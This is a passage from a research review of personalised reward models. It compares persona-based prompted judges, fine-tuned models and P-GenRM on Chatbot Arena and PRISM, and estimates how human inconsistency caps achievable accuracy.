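The personal information helped the prompted judge, but training on many people's choices helped far more. Adding personas to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy by less than one point, well within the margin of error. With smaller models, personas alone never improved the fine-tuned version. Three earlier personalised reward models did worse than the non-personal model, although the non-personal model had the advantage of training on a larger, unfiltered set of choices.

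More data per person seemed to help the prompted judge. On Chatbot Arena, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each additional comparison between 2 and 15, and five comparisons were enough to beat the judge without personal information. But Ryan and colleagues included only users who had enough comparisons for each test, so the group changed as the number of comparisons rose. People who use the site heavily may be easier to predict. Following the same people from 2 comparisons to 15 would rule out that explanation.

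The researchers also checked whether the personas described the right people. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from an AI, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona matched one of these statements. With the largest model, 56 percent of personas matched their own user's statement, and about 46 or 47 percent matched a randomly chosen user's. The difference was statistically significant, so the personas contained some individual information, but much of their content would have fitted a stranger almost as well.

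Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, report larger gains on the same benchmark with the 8B version of their model. They trained the model to read someone's past choices, write a persona suited to the current question, set scoring criteria and then score the responses. It can also repeat this process several times and average the scores, or add scores based on similar users' preferences.

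| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned reward model, not personal | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, eight evaluations | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| P-GenRM, eight similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations and eight similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The best version of P-GenRM beat the non-personal model by 8.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.8 on PRISM. Not all of this gain comes from personalisation, because P-GenRM also generates reasoning about each response before scoring it and had extra stages of training.

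The row for similar users is more informative because it comes close to testing a person's own profile against someone else's. People's own histories did better by 6.7 and 8.1 points. This is a stricter test than a comparison with a random stranger, since P-GenRM chose users whose preferences looked similar. Doubling the number of similar users to 16 lowered the best accuracies to 72.6 and 64.6 percent, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that preferences are highly individual.

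These results are hard to reconcile with the zero gap that Eldagla and colleagues found. The filtered benchmark may contain more questions on which tastes differ, and a model that reads text may detect preferences that eight fixed directions miss. Some of a person's past choices may also have come from the same conversation as the test question. Those choices would show what the person wanted in that conversation, which a similar user's history could not, even if the person had no distinctive lasting taste. Testing only on conversations from a different day than the past choices would help to show whether this explains the discrepancy.

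Asking people what they want from an AI may also be as informative as inferring it. In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model as the judge. It predicted 62.4 percent of choices without personal information, 64.0 percent when it first inferred a persona, and 64.2 percent when given the instructions that participants had written for an ideal AI.

### How much room is left

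People's own inconsistency limits the accuracy any model can achieve, so 68 percent is closer to the best possible result than it sounds. Neither Chatbot Arena nor PRISM systematically asked people to repeat their choices, so this ceiling has to be estimated from other data. The small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a ceiling of about 80 percent. If the ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X* had been independent answers, their 79 percent agreement would imply a ceiling of about 88 percent. Both estimates would be too high if people answer some comparisons much more consistently than others.

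The table shows how far the 8B models have come from chance, at 50 percent, towards each possible ceiling.

| Model | Accuracy | Distance covered if the ceiling is 80% | Distance covered if it is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, not personal | 67.2% | 57% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena, best P-GenRM | 75.9% | 86% | 68% |
| PRISM, not personal | 63.3% | 44% | 35% |
| PRISM, best P-GenRM | 68.1% | 60% | 48% |

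The true ceiling on this benchmark could be lower still. Pairs were kept if AI judges disagreed on them, and many of these may be close calls for people too. For PRISM, pairs with similar ratings were also dropped, which tends to raise the ceiling.

A better model of what people have in common would close some of the remaining gap without personal profiles. To measure how much of the gap comes from individual differences, researchers could have several people judge the same pairs of responses and then judge them again a few weeks later. If people match their own earlier choices no more often than they match each other's, even a perfect personal profile would predict their choices no better than a perfect average profile.
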